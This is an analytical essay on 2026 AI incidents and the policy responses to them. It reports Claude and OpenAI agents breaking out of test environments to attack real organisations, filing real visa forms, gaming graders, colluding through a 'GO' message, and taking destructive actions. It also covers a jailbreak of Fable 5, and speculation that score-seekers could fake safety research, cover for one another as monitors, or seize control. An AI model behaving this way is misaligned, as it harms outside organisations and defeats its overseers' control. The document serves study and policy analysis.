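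### Anthropic's break-ins, visa forms and a false tip

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In 141,006 test runs, it found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most damaging case, Claude got into a company's database and reached several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

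A wider search in August found a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic had at first called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but in a September assessment it described them as misaligned. It reported that the models had been biased toward concluding that real targets were simulated, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When its researchers reran parts of the worst case with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

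In the January case, a Claude model broke into real systems six months before the Hugging Face incident, at about the time of the Mexican breach. Gambit's report on the Mexican breach appeared within weeks, but the January case stayed in unread transcripts until August, so people heard about it after the other two.

In October Anthropic disclosed some less serious behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had run commands on a server through a basic flaw, got around limits on data or web access, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local governments. The company judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins.

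Claude submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, and officials had not processed any when the problem came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The applications were incomplete. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the practice environments had failed to load beforehand, and that the White House's new AI task force demanded immediate disclosure of such behaviour in response. Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task.

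The false police tip seems to have had a different cause. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, as its operators had asked. One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police and listed unsolved murders. Claude filled in the page's form, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

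That was 81 days after the tip. The break-in of January 2026 went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the three that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had not started looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and said they saw nothing to suggest that its own systems would have caught the incidents. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had detected the activity. Hugging Face was unusual in catching its intruder within days, which is one reason its case became the famous one.

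More cases came out over the following months. In *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, Liu and Gold reported for CNN on the UK AISI test in which an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. The agent ran on Anthropic's most advanced model, and the institute had lowered its safeguards for the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

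### Scoring the forecast

The easiest threshold to meet is the first harm to anyone, and misuse and accidents met it long ago. People were making sexual deepfakes of celebrities in 2017, and a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The earliest known break-in by a misaligned model was in 2026. The forecast is clearly right on this measure, but that matters little because few governments change course over the first injury from a new technology.

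Misuse and accidents also come first if the threshold is the first national news story. The Uber death made national news immediately. The main counterexample is Sydney, the Bing chatbot that declared its love for a New York Times journalist and threatened other users in February 2023. Microsoft had not wanted this behavior, and the story reached the newspaper's front page before any of the events in the table. If the count starts in 2023 and includes stories without a victim, a chatbot with strange aims arguably came first. But Sydney came five years after the Uber death, and many readers saw it as a curiosity.

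The third threshold is the first event to put the control of AI on a legislature's agenda. This threshold is the most relevant of the three to the mismatch claim, and which event qualifies is disputed.

Loss of control came up in the US Congress before any shock occurred. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that safety tests should check whether a model could replicate itself and escape. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 already contained a definition of loss of control. Both relied on argument and forecast, so strictly speaking no event brought the subject to Congress.

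The earlier shocks did bring hearings, but these were mainly about unsafe products and foreign hackers, and hardly touched on whether a company can control its own models. Parents told senators in September 2025 how chatbots had treated their children, and a House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify about the Chinese hacking campaign.

After the July incidents, members of Congress sent a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, calling for oversight hearings, a full investigation of Anthropic's break-ins and federal guardrails to prevent more of them. No earlier event in the record in which models acted without instructions had led legislators to ask for so much, so by this threshold the July incidents are the strongest candidate for the first AI crisis.

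There are two good objections. First, a letter from some members only asks for something to be put on the agenda, and a stricter judge would wait for a hearing or a bill. Second, intelligence chiefs already feared what hackers might do with models like Mythos. If the Hugging Face break-in got attention partly because people had spent months worrying about AI-assisted hackers, then concern about misuse also helped to meet this threshold.

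### If the July incident was an accident

The July incident would support the forecast if it was an accident. OpenAI had set tasks that nobody could solve and had built a test environment with a hole in it, and the agents were only trying to pass. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions the view that OpenAI botched its test environment, but insists that a misaligned AI went rogue. In the OECD's incident monitor, the AI-generated text of *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) calls the behaviour "a malfunction or misuse", and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes Anthropic's break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. A researcher counting by those labels would record neither entry as misalignment.

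A reclassification would have to apply to similar events too. Suppose that a faulty or careless set-up is enough to make an event an accident. Alternatively, suppose that an event is misalignment whenever the model had good evidence that it was going beyond what its operators wanted and carried on. The two rules give quite different records:

| Event in 2026 | A faulty set-up makes it an accident | Carrying on despite the evidence makes it misalignment |
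|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Accident | Misalignment |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes malicious software | Accident | Misalignment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Accident | Probably misalignment: it recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An unreleased Claude model breaks into a company's application | Accident | Unclear: it stopped when it realised that the target was real, but usually carried on in reruns |
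| Visa applications | Accident | Misalignment, with trivial harm |
| False police tip | Accident | Probably an accident: its operators had sent it to real webpages |

Under the first rule, the forecast is right at all three thresholds. That rule leaves almost no misalignment in the record except minor behaviour outside tests, such as the agent that shamed a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post. Under the second rule, the forecast is right about the first harm and the first headline, but probably wrong about the control of AI.

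The second rule fits the evidence about Hugging Face better. A hole in the test environment explains how the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them attacked another company after recognising that this was not their task. People will also keep building faulty set-ups, so the first rule would classify nearly every future case of misalignment as an accident.

But under the second rule, anyone who counts the visa applications as misalignment also has a reason to count the suicides linked to chatbots that ignored their developers' instructions. Misalignment would then have killed people and made national news well before the Hugging Face break-in, though almost everyone treated those cases as a problem of unsafe products.

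## How an event comes to be read as one kind of risk

The second part of the mismatch claim is that people will blame the first alarming event on hackers, terrorists or defective products. Before that, someone has to detect the event, trace it to an AI system, name a cause and decide what lesson to draw. Different people control these steps, and most of them benefit more from some conclusions than from others.

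### Who decides what happened

The victim or the developer is usually the one who detects an incident. A company that loses data has a strong reason to look for the intruder. Hugging Face was already using language models to sort through its security alerts, and it then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But when a model misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, no outsider loses anything and only the developer has the records. OpenAI had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The public is therefore more likely to hear about misuse than about misalignment, even if both happen equally often.

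Tracing depends even more on the developer. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it, but only OpenAI could match the stolen credentials to its own files. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI published far more detail than it had to. A less forthcoming company might have fixed the problem quietly and left Hugging Face looking for a hacker. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives one reason for silence: a candid report of what failed and when the company knew is as useful to someone suing the company as it is to engineers.

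The developer also strongly influences what the cause is called. Astral Codex Ten contrasts the title of OpenAI's first statement, in which the two companies "partner to address" a security incident, with a BBC headline saying that OpenAI's AI went rogue. Describing a partnership makes the company look better, while a rogue AI attracts more readers. Officials might have offered a third account, but the FBI declined to comment in the first days (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Officials also have a reason to prefer causes they already have the power to act on. For example, the police have procedures for pursuing a hacker but not for dealing with a model that cheated on a test.

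METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder reports that METR also wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. This would give outsiders a say in determining the cause, but it wouldn't settle what lesson people draw from an incident. Campaigners and politicians often have a lesson ready before the event happens.

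### Eight tests for a warning shot

The LessWrong essay that grades possible warning shots has eight tests. The eighth, which hasn't been mentioned yet, is that somebody has a suitable policy ready. The attribution to AI doesn't have to be correct, and "backlash" means hostility to continued AI development. The essay grades events as pass, uncertain or fail on the first seven tests, and leaves out the eighth because it depends little on the kind of event.

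This is roughly how its reasoning applies to two events that people often imagine:

| Test | AI-assisted pandemic | Attack on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, since models can already help more people to develop pathogens | Plausible, since hackers did this even before they had AI agents |
| Timely | Doubtful, since a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continues | Possible soon, since agents already carry out most of some hacking operations |
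| Visceral | Strong | Strong if it interrupts a service that people depend on |
| Sudden | Strong | Doubtful, since people may get used to a gradual increase in attacks |
| Unexpected | Strong | Weak, unless the damage or the AI's contribution is exceptional |
| Attributed to AI | Weak | Fairly strong |
| Backlash | Weak | Weak at first, but stronger if AI defences keep failing |
| Policy ready | Not graded | Not graded |

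The pandemic would be very hard to attribute. Even if an AI company kept its records, the attacker could have divided the work among several accounts and models so that no single conversation looked incriminating. A competent attacker would probably avoid company-run models and use one that nobody was monitoring.

For infrastructure, the essay compares two real attacks that did not involve AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. The attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. The American attack was technically less impressive than the Ukrainian one but disrupted far more people's daily lives.

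Even a visceral attack might not turn people against AI. Besides creating demand for AI defences, it could make them angry with somebody else. If a foreign government was responsible, the attack would probably be part of a larger crisis, and the public would be angry with that government. People who saw armed robots suppressing a crowd might blame the police or the robots' manufacturer and give little thought to the companies developing the AI.

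None of the eight tests concerns whether the event shows misalignment. A terrorist attack could pass them all, and the essay assumes that a strong enough backlash would then restrain every kind of dangerous AI development. In this respect it agrees with the opposing view that any large shock can help, but it is pessimistic because it doubts that the backlash will come. The backlash test also reflects the essay's aim of halting frontier development. A government could require testing of models' aims without the public becoming hostile to AI, so anyone who would be satisfied with that policy has less reason to despair about an infrastructure attack.

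### When the first explanation settles

The essay that argues against waiting for disasters to persuade people describes how a misaligned AI could kill people without being identified as the cause. In its example, an AI that controls intensive care machines decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and it kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. The first explanation to reach the national press is a power cut, while another hospital blames a bad software update on an IT worker's best guess. Lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients, and one victim's family suspects murder.

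Many people decide that the deaths were accidents or equipment failures before anyone understands how many there were. Investigators eventually find the true cause, but by then much of the public has lost interest or doesn't believe them. Some people start debating whether such patients should have been on life support. The next time an AI may have killed people, the public worries less because the story is familiar.

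This story is invented, and it depends on the deaths looking unrelated for a long time. In the real break-in of July 2026, the first explanation, that an outside attacker had used somebody's AI, was also wrong. But it lasted only five days, so people had little time to become attached to it, and OpenAI itself corrected it.

Some of them had already drawn a lesson before OpenAI came forward on 21 July, though. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), published on 20 July, reported on commercial models' refusals to help Hugging Face investigate. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, still assumed that people had started the attack. He argued that defenders needed the same abilities as attackers and that open-source AI was the fastest way to provide them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that the safeguards had impaired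 the defence and that limiting American models only made the country less competitive.

The correction did not change this lesson much. When OpenAI announced the next day that its own models were responsible, the announcement quoted Delangue as saying the incident proved his company's long-held belief that AI safety would be solved in the open, with broad access for defenders. He could still draw that conclusion because commercial models had refused to help, and the attacker's identity did not change that. His company's own disclosure was more cautious and said the refusals were not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

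### Four readings of July 2026

After 21 July nearly everyone was discussing the same basic facts, but people drew very different conclusions from them.

Security specialists could treat the incident as a familiar kind of failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the intruder's speed and autonomy as new, but not its methods. Most of the lessons it draws predate the incident, such as isolating systems that run code, limiting what each credential allows, and watching the accounts that machines use. Much evidence supports this reading, because the agents relied on exposed credentials and software flaws. It also suits people whose job is to fix such problems. But more capable agents will find flaws that these agents missed, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that better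 security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) emphasised hacking ability instead. It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the primary lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities. It also mentioned a need for better alignment, but it said much more about what its models could do and invited defenders to apply for access to them. This allowed OpenAI to present an embarrassing failure partly as evidence of how powerful its products were.

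Some people went further and dismissed the incident as a marketing stunt. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion and replied that Hugging Face would have to be part of the conspiracy too. Platformer also called the theory ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models and taken several days to notice.

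Restricting who can use the most capable models would not have prevented this break-in, because OpenAI had already restricted access to the main model involved. Restricting access is a misuse control, and it is the obvious policy if dangerous capability is the problem.

Willison's conclusion was closer to Delangue's. He already knew OpenAI was responsible, but he thought the story made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was hurting defenders. Chinese open-weight models seemed to have none of the restrictions that Hugging Face had run into. Delangue had a commercial interest in this argument because his business is built around open-source AI, but that doesn't make it wrong. People used this crisis to argue for fewer misuse controls, whereas the mismatch claim predicts that a crisis will lead to more of them.

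Others immediately saw the incident as misalignment. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi quotes the OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll, who wrote that if the incident did not convince people about misalignment, he did not know what would. OpenAI was emphasising capability that same day, but its August statement, five weeks later, was much closer to Carroll's view.

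Some people who favoured this reading had worried about misalignment for years. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* presents the break-in as a sign that people are losing control of AI agents. The organisation, which gives career advice, has considered this the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the break-in was a major warning shot and possibly the last. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the agents' own records.

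OpenAI found in those records that some agents called the hacking unethical and refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. These agents had access to the same message board as the attackers and could have used the same flaws, so the flaws alone can't explain the attack.

The security, capability and misalignment readings can all be true. The break-in needed flaws in the defences, models skilled enough to exploit them, and models disposed to do so. Removing any one of these would have prevented it, so choosing one as the cause is partly a choice about what to fix. The case for open defensive tools is different because it concerns the refusals, which made the response harder but did not cause the break-in.

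Fixing the models' willingness to misbehave would do the most good in the long run, because it would help in every environment, not just the one that failed. But it is the hardest fix to make, and nobody can yet be sure that it has worked. An official who must act within a month can fully accept the misalignment reading and still have good reasons to start with security.

### A less dangerous kind of misalignment

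In July 2026, before OpenAI had published its technical report, a group of AI safety researchers wrote on LessWrong that the break-in was clearly misalignment but not scheming, the long-term concealment of aims that their field fears most. To them, the OpenAI models looked more like score-seekers, which try to get the highest mark from whatever is grading their current task and ignore instructions, side effects and later consequences.

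The researchers gave several reasons to worry less about score-seekers. A model that pursues only its current score has little reason to sabotage research that would make future models safer. It may also be less likely to protect other models. If a company uses it to monitor another model and rewards it for reporting misconduct, it should do so. And because the prospect of being caught afterwards does little to deter it, it will probably cause more incidents that people can notice and learn from.

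They still considered a score-seeker a serious danger. AI companies hope AI systems will do much of the research on making later systems safe. A score-seeker could produce research that looks successful to its graders but doesn't work, and people might not find out until they had built a far more capable system. A very capable score-seeker might also conclude that the most reliable way to keep its score high was to take control from the humans who set it.

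The break-in also weakened some people's hope that models would stick to the sort of behaviour their developers had rewarded, even when something very different would get them a better score. OpenAI had presumably never rewarded a model for hacking an outside company, yet the agents did it when they predicted it would help.

The obvious remedy, training a model against every kind of cheating its developer can detect, could make things worse. Only the best-hidden kinds may remain, and the model might eventually become a schemer. A government that responded to the events of July 2026 by demanding fewer visible incidents could encourage this. So even a misalignment shock may lead to policies that address the wrong kind of misalignment.

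The reports published in August support most of this account but complicate the claim about cooperation. The agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer, as score-seekers would. But OpenAI also found that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials for the group. It believes this tendency began with training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. Models that help one another at the expense of their own scores might also cover for one another when a company uses them as monitors.

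### The federal definition of a control incident

In October 2026 the US standards institute (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA) officially recognised events in which an AI agent acts without instructions. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents.

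Under this guidance, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise a policy, control or security measure the operator had imposed to limit the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the actions. The limit can be implicit, and the incident doesn't have to harm anyone outside the organisation.

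A cybersecurity incident endangers information or a computer system, or breaks the rules that protect them. The same event can also be a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble.

The guidance treats an agent directed by an adversary as a separate case. The adversary might hide instructions in text that the agent will read (a prompt injection), or might have built a secret trigger into the model. The agent's actions then count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident.

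| Event | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker steals a model's weights | No | Yes |
| Hidden text on a webpage makes an agent send passwords to a criminal | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| A Claude model that should be using a practice form submits real visa applications | Probably | Probably not |

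Hoefer uses the visa applications to show the difference, because nobody had hacked the model and the State Department said its own systems were never compromised.

Applying the definition doesn't require determining why an agent acted as it did, which is difficult. An agent that misunderstood its limits and one that deliberately ignored them can both cause a control incident, so the category includes some accidents as well as misalignment. It also covers agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error, so the July break-in can still count despite the hole in OpenAI's test environment. An earlier NIST proposal put "misuse or malfunction" into a single category, which would have grouped a criminal's use of a chatbot with a model that acted by itself.

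One exchange during the July break-in is harder to classify because it is unclear whether an agent acted without instructions. The agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but reasoned that it should not and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

The operator, OpenAI, had not told either agent to attack Hugging Face. The definition of a control incident covers "one or more" agents, so it makes more sense to consider the two together than to treat the second as an adversarial source. Nobody outside the pair had directed them, and together they broke their operator's limits, so this was a control incident. If the second agent counted as an adversarial source, the first would have been following an adversary's instruction, and its action would not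 have been the primary cause of a control incident. A group of agents could then turn any uninstructed action into an instructed one by giving each other orders.

The answer would change if a human hacker had found the message board and written "GO", because the attack that followed would then be an adversary's work. But the agents had already escaped and created the message board without being told to, and that would still be a control incident. Investigators would have to treat the event as two incidents, though the public might well remember only the hacker.

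People still treat the subject as computer security despite its separate name. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described the document as the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for protecting the environments in which companies test AI models. This description is fair, since the agencies published the document as "Joint Cybersecurity Information" and based much of it on existing security practice. But a legislator who read only the news would probably not learn that the document also covers an agent that makes payments or moves machinery without permission.

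### The danger of overrating loss of control

Under the mismatch claim, the mistake to avoid is neglecting misalignment. Governments could also make the opposite mistake, giving too much attention to a risk with weak evidence behind it while scams, deepfakes and unsafe products harm people.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would apply outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

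They concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. Six of the eight properties received the same grade. The evidence on autonomous replication was too contradictory to support even that, and the evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned slightly against it. None of the studies gave strong reason to think its results would hold in the real world, because most used artificial situations or pushed the models toward the behaviour being studied.

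Uuk and colleagues warn that overestimating these risks could divert regulators from more immediate and easily measured harms. They give equal weight to the danger of underestimating them, which could leave safety measures lagging behind the technology. They also point out that the evidence for loss of control may always be weaker than the evidence for simpler risks, partly because a responsible researcher can't release a dangerous model as an experiment. A regulator that demanded the same standard of proof for every risk would therefore tend to neglect loss of control.

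The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the July break-in. One of the main doubts it raises about reward hacking is whether the behaviour would appear without special encouragement from researchers. In that incident, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, but nobody had asked its agents to cheat, and the company they attacked was real. This makes the evidence for reward hacking considerably stronger. It adds much less to the evidence for self-preservation, because the agents were trying to pass a test and some of them ended their own runs early to help the others.

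## What governments did after misuse and content shocks

The third part of the mismatch claim is that governments write policy for the kind of harm they have just seen. In response to several misuse and content shocks between 2024 and 2026, officials and legislators in the United States and Canada wrote rules on content, restricted who could use powerful models, and called for more AI in cyber defence.

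| Shock | Response | Time it took | Anything on misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025 | 16 months | No |
| First lawsuit over a teenager's death, October 2024 | California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 | 12 months | No |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026 | Months to a bill, which is still in committee | Not directly |
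| Debut of Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | US executive order, June 2026 | 2 months | No |
| Report of a way around an Anthropic model's safeguards, June 2026 | US export controls on two models | 3 days after their release | No |
| AI-assisted attacks and flaws found by AI, autumn 2026 | Letter from two US senators, November 2026 | About a month | Yes, in one of its two priorities |

The times are a rough guide, because several events usually lay behind each response.

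### Rules on content

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent if the image causes harm or the publisher meant it to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three years if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and try to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

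AGORA, a database of AI laws, dates the bill to 16 January 2025 in its entry *TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025)*. Congress passed it on 28 April and the president signed it on 19 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The criminal provision took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process. The act therefore did not yet require platforms to remove the sexual images of real women and children that Grok users made the following winter.

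The act punishes the person who publishes an image and puts a duty on the site that hosts it. Neither provision depends on how an AI model behaves. The act also covers authentic intimate images and forgeries made with ordinary editing software, so Congress was partly addressing a problem older than generative AI.

California's SB 243 followed the deaths linked to chatbots. The law, published as *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is AI. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.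 People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 deals only with what chatbots produce. It doesn't require operators to find out why a chatbot disobeyed its developer's instructions. The law also excludes bots that a business uses only for purposes such as internal research or technical assistance, so it would not apply to agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

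An earlier version of the bill would have required third-party audits. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support because of this and other changes. The audits would have covered suicide safeguards, but they would also have given the state some experience with outside inspection of AI companies. A follow-up bill, SB 300, again concerned sexual content shown to minors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

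In Canada, the shock was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI faced lawsuits for failing to tell the police about users who had planned scenarios involving gun violence, and Sam Altman apologised. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes part of the government's Bill C-34 as a direct response. Companies would have to report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police when a user poses a risk to others. As described, this is a weaker duty than having to notify the police.

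Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. Its best-known provision is a temporary ban on social media accounts for children under 16, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The bill would also create an independent regulator, forbid chatbots to pose as humans and require chatbot companies to intervene in crises.

In September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, and British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) noted that it was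 unclear whether he meant anything beyond the existing bill.

If the reports were right, OpenAI's product had done something the company presumably did not want. A government could have asked why the model behaved that way and how its developer had tested it, questions close to alignment. But when Marc Miller, the minister responsible, defended C-34 before a parliamentary committee in November, he still treated the Tumbler Ridge shooting as a problem of harmful content, citing it as an example of what online hate can lead to. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) quotes his testimony.

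The bill may yet reach further than that, because it would impose a general duty on chatbot companies to act "responsibly". Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of a Canadian AI safety organisation, said in The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. Geist complained in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the government had left dozens of key issues to future regulations.

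All three cases support the third link, since each measure closely matches the harm that came before it. But they are an easy test, because nobody would expect a law on nude images to deal with the aims of an AI system, whether or not shocks distort policy.

### Rules on users and access

AI-run hacking is a harder test because it raises questions about the models as well as the hackers. A model that can carry out most of an attack for someone might also be able to carry one out without being told to.

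The first response in Congress focused on the hackers. Several weeks after Anthropic disclosed the Chinese spying campaign of 2025, US Senators Hassan and Ernst wrote to the National Cyber Director about the threat from foreign adversaries who deploy autonomous AI systems. They asked how the government was tracking and responding to such attacks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The campaign was new because of the AI's autonomy, but the senators treated that autonomy as a capability of the attackers.

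Mythos prompted a broader reaction. In May 2026, a month after its debut, members of the House of Representatives wrote to the White House that the lesson was "not limited to cybersecurity", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They wanted federal agencies to be able to recognise any important new capability and respond quickly. In the letter, published on a House website by a member's office, they also asked for clear criteria for expanding, limiting or delaying access to such models.

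President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was much narrower. It set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That release may come earlier than the public one, though news reports often described the arrangement as access before public release. The order rules out any mandatory licence and tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to hack.

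The order would therefore cover a model that was superb at hacking even if it was perfectly obedient, but not a model that deceived its developers and was mediocre at hacking. It also does not direct officials to check covered models for deception.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the order closely resembles a mandatory Biden administration requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden's 2023 order covered models that could help with weapons or hacking, and models that could evade human control through deception. Trump's order revived early government access to models but kept only the hacking criterion.

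This is the best evidence in the record for the third link. The new policy covered only the danger that Mythos had made vivid, even though legislators had just told the White House that the lesson was wider than hacking and an earlier president had used a wider definition.

But the kind of shock may not fully explain this. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A president that reluctant to regulate might have chosen the narrowest available measure after any shock. The order was also narrower than Biden's, but it did more than the policy in force the day before.

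### Why the government withdrew two Anthropic models

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

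The government did not publish the order or explain it at first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reported speculation that officials were targeting the company, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. But officials gave fairly consistent reasons, in the letter and afterwards, all concerning who might get hold of the models.

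The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, which include China and Russia. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the diversion risk in the letter.

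In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick also referred to "diversion risks" in a statement when he withdrew the controls (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details, and said it understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration.

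These accounts are compatible, since a jailbreak would give a foreign spy a way to use Fable's hacking abilities, and the risk of diversion gave the Commerce Department a legal reason to act. Anthropic may well be right that this jailbreak was trivial. Either way, none of the stated reasons concerns what the models might do by themselves.

The solution was also aimed at misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, and quicker warnings about serious jailbreaks. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how dangerous a jailbreak is, based on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack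 the jailbreak works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day.

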